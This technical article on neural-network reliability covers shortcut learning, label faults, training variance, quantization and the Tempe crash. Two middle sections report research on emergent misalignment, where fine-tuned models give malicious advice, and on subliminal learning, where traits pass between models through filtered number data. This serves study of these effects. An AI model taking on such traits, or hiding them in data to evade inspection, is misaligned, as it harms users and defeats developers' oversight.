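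A network can easily learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. The researchers trained a separate network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. A metal token that technicians place on the patient was a strong clue. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

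To test whether the pneumonia network used this information, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 at those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. A stronger link between hospital and disease raised the score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

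The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The network trained on both original datasets scored highest in Indiana, so pooling the data did not obviously harm it. But a developer who tested it only on the pooled X-rays would have expected a score of 0.931 in Indiana, where it actually scored 0.815.

The problem can persist even when all the data come from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones without error, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The researchers discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

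Testing a network at another hospital would not reveal some shortcuts. Zech and colleagues point out that chest tubes, which treat a collapsed lung, are common in NIH images labelled with that condition. A network that detects tubes could score well wherever doctors use them, yet miss a collapsed lung in emergency patients who have not been treated.

Performance can also fall within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. This drop alone does not prove that the network relied on a shortcut.

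### Coverage gaps, wrong labels and synthetic data

In ordinary safety software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code without guessing. Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that a network's training data take the place of these most detailed requirements. A flaw in the data is then like a flaw in a specification, and even training that works perfectly will reproduce it.

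The paper lists nine properties that training data need, including sufficiency, consistency and freedom from bias, and illustrates them with an imaginary drone. The drone's network receives two acceleration readings, a height from a laser altimeter and an airspeed, and classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The paper presents an argument and reports no experiments, but the drone is a useful example of three kinds of fault.

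The first is a gap in coverage. If the developers record landings only in mild weather, the average loss includes no landings on ice. The network's behavior on ice then depends on how its structure extrapolates, however many mild landings the training set contains. Sensor failures cause a similar gap, because nobody wants to land a drone with a broken altimeter just to record the data. Banks and Ashmore would include examples in which one sensor fails, such as a height reading of 100 feet when every other reading indicates a landing, but they think it would be unreasonable to require examples of three simultaneous failures. The developer can forbid use in conditions the data don't cover until someone collects the missing examples.

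Wrong labels cause different faults depending on whether the errors are random. Suppose a group of almost identical records has the label 1 in a share q of cases and 0 in the rest. If the network outputs p for all of them, its average squared loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest at p = q. If careless labellers get 10% of the labels wrong at random, the best output is 0.9 where the answer should be 1, and 0.1 where it should be 0. A threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer. But if all the labellers follow the same mistaken rule for one kind of landing, q for that group is 0 instead of 1, and a network that fits the data perfectly is wrong every time. Random errors can do damage too, because a large network may fit individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

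The same formula applies when every label is right. Banks and Ashmore describe a drone landing very smoothly in wet conditions. Stray reflections make the altimeter read high, and the accelerometers register almost nothing, so the readings look like those of a drone in flight. If 30% of such records are landings and 70% are flights, the best output for "landing" is 0.3, so the network misses all these landings. Relabelling the records cannot fix this, but adding another sensor might.

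Inconsistent labels can also create a shortcut. In the pneumonia study, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a patient as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other hospitals used. Zech and colleagues believe that this rule and a sicker group of patients account for Mount Sinai's high rate of positive cases. To the extent that the label depended on the hospital's rule, recognising the hospital helped predict the label.

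Synthetic data, which a program generates, can fill some gaps, especially for failures that are too dangerous to record. But they can multiply whatever is wrong with the original data. Suppose three of 1,000 recorded landings were on gravel, all in a strong headwind. A generator that enlarges the set a thousandfold while keeping its patterns will produce about 3,000 gravel landings, all in a strong headwind. The enlarged set still contains no information about landing on gravel in still air, even though 3,000 examples may look like good coverage. Banks and Ashmore therefore want developers to check synthetic data as carefully as real data.

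*AFE 87* (2020), the report of an AVSI project that included Airbus, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, similarly concluded that developers must properly manage the data they use to build such systems. Regulators have since set objectives for data quality.

### Which examples an output depends on

A developer who has checked a dataset for these problems still does not know which examples led to a particular output. To measure this, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took many random halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and trained a new network on each half. For a chosen image, they recorded each network's margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

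They then fitted a simple formula, the datamodel, which predicts the margin from the list of images in the half:

predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over every training image i in the half

Each training image has its own weight θᵢ, which is positive if including the image tends to help and negative if it tends to hurt. The researchers trained 300,000 networks on halves of CIFAR-10 and used the same networks to fit a separate datamodel for every image. On new halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins averaged over 100 training runs. The effects of the training images therefore almost add up, which is surprising because training takes hundreds of steps and the network is far from linear.

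A datamodel can show how fragile an answer is. Suppose the predicted margin for a picture of a dog is 3 with the whole training set, and the 40 most helpful training images have weights of 0.08 each. Removing them lowers the predicted margin by 3.2 to −0.2, so the network should get the picture wrong. For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues searched for small groups of training images whose removal would make the answer wrong, and retrained networks to check the results. For about half the test images, removing a chosen 0.4% of the training set was enough. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 images was enough. Mislabelling was more effective than removal, since 35 well-chosen wrong labels could change the answer for half the test images.

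The training images with the largest weights usually looked like the test image. A network's answer can therefore depend on a small group of similar examples. This helps explain why a small gap in the training data or a batch of consistent label errors can do so much harm on one kind of input. The method also revealed near-copies of test images in the training set.

A datamodel describes the average result of many training runs, so it may be wrong about the one network that a developer releases. It also requires a great many runs, which was practical for small networks that train in seconds but not for a large language model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studying how fine-tuning affects language models instead looked for signals inside the network that link a whole dataset to a change in behaviour. Two discoveries from 2025 prompted much of this work.

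### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that it can change much more than the specialised skill. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. The model also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

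In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. After fine-tuning, they asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

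Models fine-tuned on wrong answers in any of the subjects became misaligned, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not. A model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code examples were bad. They then examined the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into features that often correspond to recognisable themes. One feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still showed no misalignment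 on the 44 questions.

A language model may learn to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. If it is then fine-tuned on examples of bad advice, strengthening an unpleasant character makes that advice more likely and so lowers the loss. This also changes the model's answers to other questions, but the loss does not measure that change because the fine-tuning set contains no examples of such questions.

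Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal values before fine-tuning to measure the distance between 822 test prompts and the fine-tuning examples. The closer a prompt was to the examples, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They found no such trend when they only instructed a model to play an evil character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that misalignment was uneven across questions and that the model's internal values before fine-tuning could help predict where it would occur.

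Li and colleagues also rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code. The rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The two explanations may both be true, since a feature for unpleasant characters could still be involved even when the effect is strongest near the training examples. But the effect of format makes it hard to believe that the content of the bad examples alone determines the outcome.

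Other results confirm that the effect is real and depends on the mixture of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of questions outside the training subject after fine-tuning on medical or sports data, and to 35% after fine-tuning on financial data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), ordinary conversations made up half of the training set for each of six such models, and only one model showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

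A reviewer who reads every example could therefore find the bad advice about cars and still be unable to foresee the advice about robbing banks. The effect depends partly on the format of the examples, which a reviewer can see, but also on the proportion of bad ones and on the rest of the data, which a reviewer can't see in any single example. A developer has to notice the misalignment before repairing it, but the repair was easy for GPT-4o trained on insecure code, at least as measured by the rate of misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues reduced that rate to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code.

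### Subliminal learning

Bad advice is visible in the data, but a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. A researcher gives a language model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The researcher fine-tunes another model, the student, on the requests and answers, and asks it about animals. Before fine-tuning in the number experiments, a filter removes any answer that contains anything other than numbers.

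*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) indicates the size of the effect. After fine-tuning on a million number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student built on the same model as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80% of answers. A student built on a different model, Llama 3.1, did so in a few percent of answers after training on the same numbers, up from none out of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run.

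A toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose its only weight is w, it answers questions about numbers with w and questions about animals with 2w, and w starts at 1. Training the teacher to change its animal answer from 2 to 3 raises w to 1.5, so its number answer also changes from 1 to 1.5. A student that starts from w = 1 and learns to answer 1.5 to the number question also ends up with w = 1.5. Its animal answer is now 3, although it never saw a question about animals. In a network with separate weights for numbers and animals, the same training would leave the animal answer unchanged.

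The argument extends to real networks when the changes are small. Let δ be the teacher's parameters minus the starting parameters it shares with the student. On any input, the teacher's and student's initial outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The dot product of this movement with δ is a positive multiple of |Jδ|², which is never negative. The first step therefore never moves the student opposite to the teacher's change, whatever the input is about.

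Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling the teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal values. The student learns a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait. Vectors from one model generally did not help predict another model's number sequences, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between models.

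Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition depends on a number called the rank. With a teacher that favoured wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, close to the original 8.9%. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The rate at rank 32 also fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples.

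Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) later obtained the effect while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, so the effect does not require LoRA. They also tested whether teacher and student must share a base model. In each comparison, they counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did. The controls were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

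| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different structures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model thus makes the effect much stronger and more reliable, but the effect can occur without one. The researchers also replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Part of the signal is therefore that some numbers are more common than usual. A statistician could detect this, but could not tell from the numbers alone that they encode a liking for elephants.

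Traits more useful than a favourite animal can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated requests. A student built on the same model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. In the strongest case, its score rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve.

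Subliminal learning is harder to detect by inspecting data than emergent misalignment, because the data may contain no bad examples. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that even if a developer traced an unwanted behaviour to the data responsible, the connection between them would remain unclear. A developer who trains on another model's output should at least record which model produced it and whether the two models share a base model. The trained network may be easier to inspect than the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes using the changes in a student network's weights to identify the traits it acquired, without access to the training examples.

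## Why training the same network twice gives two different functions

Training the same structure on the same data twice normally produces two different functions. The two networks usually score almost the same on the test set, but they disagree about some individual inputs.

Several random choices vary between the runs. Training starts from random weights. The program shuffles the examples, because it calculates each step of gradient descent from a small batch of them instead of the whole training set. Many developers also flip or crop images at random, or switch off random units during training. These choices all come from a random number generator. A starting number called the seed determines the generator's sequence, so a developer can repeat the choices by reusing the seed.

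Arithmetic can also make two training runs differ. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1.00 for 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 if it adds from left to right, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. A graphics processor divides long sums among many small calculating units and may combine their results in a different order each time. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. Developers can force a fixed order in the software library they tested, but this reduces speed by about 15%.

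### How a small difference grows

Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w² for its only training example, whose correct answer is 1. The loss is (w² − 1)², which is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent replaces w by w + 0.4w(1 − w²), so near zero each step multiplies w by about 1.4. If one run starts at 0.001 and another at −0.001, then after 25 steps they are within 0.01 of 1 and −1 respectively. Both runs now have almost no loss, but if the network outputs w for some other input, one run outputs about 1 and the other about −1.

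Summers and Dinneen found a similar sensitivity in a real network with 14 layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10, then repeated the run, changing only one initial weight, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After one pass through the training data (an epoch), the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three. By the end of training it had almost closed, with the networks reaching accuracies of 90.0% and 90.12%.

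The finished networks still differed in their individual answers. In a larger experiment, Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time over 100 runs each. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the order of examples varied, 10.5% when only the rounding varied, and 10.7% when everything varied at once. Controlling one source of randomness therefore does very little to reduce disagreement unless the developer controls all of them.

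Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied networks partway through training, altered one copy, then trained both identically. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge, but the effect faded quickly when the change came later. Pretrained networks, which had already had a long first round of training on general data, were far more stable, although more pretraining made some language models less stable. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, whereas in the one-weight example it does at first.

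### Equal scores and different behaviour

Underspecification means that many different functions pass the same training and test requirements. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for it by training networks that differed only in their random choices and giving them stress tests, sets of unusual inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness.

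They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, on ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests included digitally damaged ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a run from the average) in brackets.

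| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Across training runs of ResNet-50, accuracy on pixelated images varied about 20 times as much as accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted which runs would do well on damaged ones.

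The researchers did the same with a network that detects diabetic eye disease, fine-tuning it ten times and testing each version on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more across the ten networks on these images than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had similar confidence levels for all four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera.

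The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Across the ten runs, accuracy varied more on individual skin types than overall, but small samples could explain most of this. The exception was skin type IV (p = 0.03), which made up about a fifth of the test images, but the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

In the pneumonia study, recognising the hospital raised the score, so training would tend to favour that shortcut in every run. But sometimes a network that relies on a shortcut scores no better than one that does not, and underspecification then leaves the choice between them to chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely each version's association of professions with women matched the actual share of women in those jobs. This correlation ranged from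 0.3 to 0.7, while the versions' agreement with human judges stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

### Whether the variation matters

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) argues that most of the variation in ordinary test scores is noise from the limited size of the test set. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half scored only 0.02 percentage points above average on the other.

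A run's errors on different images are almost independent, so its score varies much like the number of heads in a long series of coin tosses. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and 21.8% did. For a task with two classes, an average error rate e and n test images, Jordan derived a variance between runs of about e/(2n). With 6% errors and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is √(0.06/20,000), or 0.17 percentage points, even if every run is equally good on new images. For the CIFAR-10 network, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points.

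Jordan's result does not contradict the stress tests, which use different inputs. D'Amour and colleagues also found little variation on ordinary images, and Jordan found real differences on unusual ones. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan's result therefore does not extend to unfamiliar inputs, and stable average accuracy does not mean that individual answers are stable. Two of Jordan's fully trained networks still disagreed on about 5% of test images. Such disagreement hardly matters to a researcher comparing training methods, but it matters to a patient whose diagnosis depends on which network reads the scan.

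*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) measured how many patients this affects. The researchers trained four network structures on each of five kinds of medical image, 50 times per combination, varying only the initial weights of the last layer. All but two of these 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group, but the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one structure on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The researchers suggest using several networks and referring a case to a doctor when the networks disagree. This would not catch every error, since on some images all 50 networks gave the same wrong answer.

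The effect is larger in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model six times, each with a different random seed. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training set, but by 8.57 points on another collection, Common Voice. Training on about twice as much data, and more varied data, reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

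In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), 278 small transformers learned about the positions of cities from statements such as the distance between two of them. Their final losses were within 5% of each other. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. On new examples of this kind, the median accuracy was 89%. On questions that mixed cities from both groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, depending mainly on the seed used in pretraining.

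Yang and Park traced this to the networks' internal values. Training two poor networks to match the internal values of a good one raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Training them to match its outputs left them at chance, although their outputs were already similar to the good network's and became more so. The task is artificial, but the result shows that networks can behave almost identically and still differ in what they can learn next.

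Evidence from larger language models is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order was fixed. But *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites repeated training runs of the Pythia models that were broadly stable, with a few outliers.

### Choosing the best run

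Developers often train a network several times and keep the version with the best validation score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 runs will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, that would be about 0.37 points. To estimate how much of this advantage would carry over to new data, one can divide the variance in true accuracy by the variance in measured accuracy. Jordan's figures, including some for two sizes of BERT, give these results:

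| Network | Standard deviation of measured accuracy | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Share of a lucky run's advantage that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.149 points | 0.033 points | 5% |
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

Only about 0.02 of the 0.37 points would be real. Earlier researchers recommended fine-tuning BERT-large many times and keeping the best version. Jordan's results support this for BERT-large but not for BERT-base.

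When the differences are real, choosing between runs is a design decision. Suppose the developer of the eye-disease network adds images from the fifth camera to the validation set and keeps the run that does best on them. Those images then determine which weights the product has, even though training did not fit any weights to them. They are now part of the design, so the developer should check them as carefully as the training data. The developer also cannot use them as independent evidence that the network works with that camera.

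The choice of seed also affects behaviour that the validation set does not measure. In the speech experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, a developer who chose the seed with the lowest error on familiar recordings would have released the version that did worst on Common Voice.

### What retraining can break

Developers retrain networks after release, usually because they have collected more data. Suppose the old version of a runway detector is right on 9,000 of 10,000 test images. The new version corrects 300 of the 1,000 errors but gets 200 images wrong that the old version got right.

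| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,800 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 700 |

A new version of a network can raise accuracy on 10,000 test images from 90% to 91% and still get 200 images (2%) wrong that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these errors negative flips. If all 200 show runways under snow, the new version is more dangerous in winter despite its higher score, and the old version's good record on snow is no longer evidence about the product.

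Retraining a network on the same data can cause negative flips, which are inputs that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. Two of Summers and Dinneen's networks, each about 90% accurate, disagreed on 10.7% of images. If their accuracies are equal, the number of images that only the first gets right must equal the number that only the second gets right, so replacing one with the other could turn as many as 5.3% of the answers from right to wrong. New data adds to the problem. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes a high rate of negative flips when developers retrain language classifiers on a larger dataset, even though accuracy improves.

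Correcting one part of a program can also break another, so programmers rerun old tests to check for this. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) adapts this practice to networks by comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of inputs, which can include critical cases. The comparison should also cover inputs that both versions get wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) points out that a change from one wrong answer to another does not count as a flip, although users may notice it. In a safety system, the new wrong answer may be more dangerous than the old one.

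### Conversion for deployment

A network can change even without retraining. Developers usually train with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and often convert the weights to 8 or 4 bits for the product. This conversion, called quantization, saves memory and can make the network faster. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the conversion rounds each weight and slightly changes the network's scores. A change of 0.10 may change the answer if the best class leads by 0.05, but not if it leads by 3.00.

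*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for this in reward models, which are networks that judge which of two answers is better:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

Here m is the margin, meaning the difference between the two scores before conversion, σ is the typical size of the error that conversion adds to it, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. A decision with a margin of σ has a 16% chance of changing, and one with a margin of 2σ has a 2.3% chance. In each of 30 combinations of model and conversion method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had margins below 2σ. In some further tests, however, the formula predicted more changes than occurred.

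Average accuracy can hide these changes. When the researchers converted the language model Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits and used it as a judge, 6.37% of its decisions changed. Of those, 96 became right and 94 became wrong, so accuracy rose by 0.07 percentage points. How many answers change also depends on the task. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that 12 to 30% of answers to school mathematics problems switched between right and wrong after conversion, compared with 2 to 4% of answers to trivia questions.

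Moving a network to different hardware can have a similar effect without any change to the weights, because another chip may add numbers in a different order. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work in which answers changed when researchers switched the software that runs the network, restarted it or grouped the inputs differently. So Forsberg and colleagues' observation that a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input holds only if the arithmetic is fixed too. A developer who tests the original network on a workstation has tested a slightly different function from the one in the product. To find the difference, the developer has to run the converted network on the product's hardware and compare each answer with the original network's, starting with the inputs that had the smallest margins.

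## How design choices become systematic faults

Once a developer has fixed the weights and the order of the arithmetic, chance no longer affects what a network computes. Its errors follow deterministically from its design, so they fit IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure.

With its first set of weights, the door monitor's output depends only on the sum s of the two readings. The output is s up to s = 1 and 2 − s above that, so it exceeds 0.5 whenever s is between 0.5 and 1.5. Even when both sensors are right, every press with these weights therefore stops on a false alarm at every door position between 0.25 and 0.75, not just when the door is half open.

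Errors form groups like this because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 1, 0.5 above the threshold. Moving both readings by d changes the output by 2d, so the error persists until d reaches 0.25. More generally, if the output for one input is wrong and lies m beyond the threshold, and the network's output changes by at most L per unit of input, then every input within a distance m/L of that one gives an output on the same side of the threshold.

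How close two inputs are for a network may not match how similar they look to a person. Moving a photograph by one pixel can change many pixel values a lot, which is how Azulay and Weiss's networks could change their answers when people saw no difference. Such errors recur whenever the network is given the same image, even though they look scattered.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow the term "defect domain" from software testing for the set of inputs on which a system behaves incorrectly. The door monitor's defect domain includes the half-open door and the positions around it. The developer of a camera network may know only the parts of its defect domain that turn up in testing or in use.

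### Whether a network's errors have a failure rate

Some engineers nevertheless give a network's errors a failure rate, much as they would for a relay. They argue that although the network is not random, its inputs are. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument for ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The same conditions always trigger a given fault, but nobody knows when those conditions will next occur, so the failures arrive unpredictably. In symbols,

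failure rate = Σ p(x) e(x)

where e(x) is 1 if the network fails on input x and 0 if it does not, and p(x) is how often x occurs in use. The values of p make up the operational profile, and all the randomness is in them.

Forsberg and colleagues treat design faults as systematic and want developers to control them through the development process, including data management. But they accept that tests can confirm a network's output only statistically.

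The two treatments can give different results in a safety calculation. Suppose a larger network monitors the press door through a camera and misses an open door once in 1,250 demands, while the relay that cuts the power sticks once in 2,000. An engineer who accepts a failure rate for the network adds the two figures and gets 0.0008 + 0.0005 = 0.0013, which is in the range for SIL 2. An engineer who considers the network's errors systematic leaves them out of the sum. The remaining 0.0005 is in the range for SIL 3, but the developer must then show that the network meets SIL 3's stricter requirements for design and checking.

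Leaving the network out of the sum can hide a known weakness behind a record of careful work, but an average that includes the network can hide who bears the risk. Suppose the network misses the open door only when low sun shines into the lens, and only one press in 1,250 faces a west window. If each press's demands all come in the late afternoon, the average is still one miss in 1,250 demands, but the worker at that press has no protection.

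An error rate per image can also be misleading. Suppose a runway detector is wrong on one image in 1,000, and an approach produces 600 images. If the errors are scattered, there will be about one error in every two approaches, and software that compares neighbouring images can discard it. If the errors occur together, as they would when snow covers the runway, the detector may work perfectly on 999 approaches and fail throughout the next one.

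A developer can estimate the failure rate by sampling inputs from actual use, but the rate depends on both the network and the operational profile. If workers at one factory open the press door quickly, perhaps one reading in 5,000 is in the door monitor's faulty range, while at a factory where they open it slowly it might be one in 50. A network with the same nine numbers would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.02% at the first factory and 2% at the second.

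### Finding where a fault comes from

To remove a systematic fault, a developer needs to know which design choice produced it.

| Origin | Example | Sign | Change that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Near-certain answers far from the training data | Every retrained version has the fault, even after the developer adds more examples of the same kind | A different activation function, stride or other part of the structure |
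| Training data | Missed runways under snow | The fault returns with every seed but shrinks when the developer changes the examples | New or corrected examples, or another sensor if the inputs cannot separate the cases |
| Training run | An eye-disease network that does badly with a new camera | Versions that differ only in their seed behave differently on the same inputs | A requirement or extra examples that rule out the bad versions, then a new choice of version |
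| Missing test | A retrained runway detector that has become worse on snow | The network fails within its operational design domain, in conditions that no test covered or that an average concealed | A test for those conditions, followed by a change to the structure, data or choice of version |

The signs in the table come from changing one thing at a time. If a runway detector misses snow-covered runways, the developer can retrain it five times, each with a new seed. If all five versions miss them, the seed is probably not the cause. If adding several thousand snow images to the training data then solves the problem, the cause was a gap in that data. If it does not, the most likely cause is the camera or the network's structure.

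A missing test lets a faulty version of a network reach users, though it does not itself cause wrong answers. Sahu and Carlan recommend building test sets from inputs likely to expose a defect, and expect the network's measured performance to fall at first. It did in both of their examples, a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector. The networks had not changed, so the lower scores revealed existing weaknesses.

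A fault can also have more than one cause. In Azulay and Weiss's networks, sensitivity to one-pixel shifts depended on both the stride and the training photographs, so adding more photographs may make the fault rarer without removing the stride's contribution.

### The collision in Tempe

Accident investigators often have only the software version in use at the time and its logs, so they cannot easily make such comparisons. They must also separate recognition errors from faults in the rest of the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did this after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night when the pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle, crossed the road where there was no crosswalk.

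Uber's system classed moving objects as vehicles, pedestrians or bicyclists, and put anything unknown in a fourth class, "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object in the "other" class had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the positions recorded under the old class.

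The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
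| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
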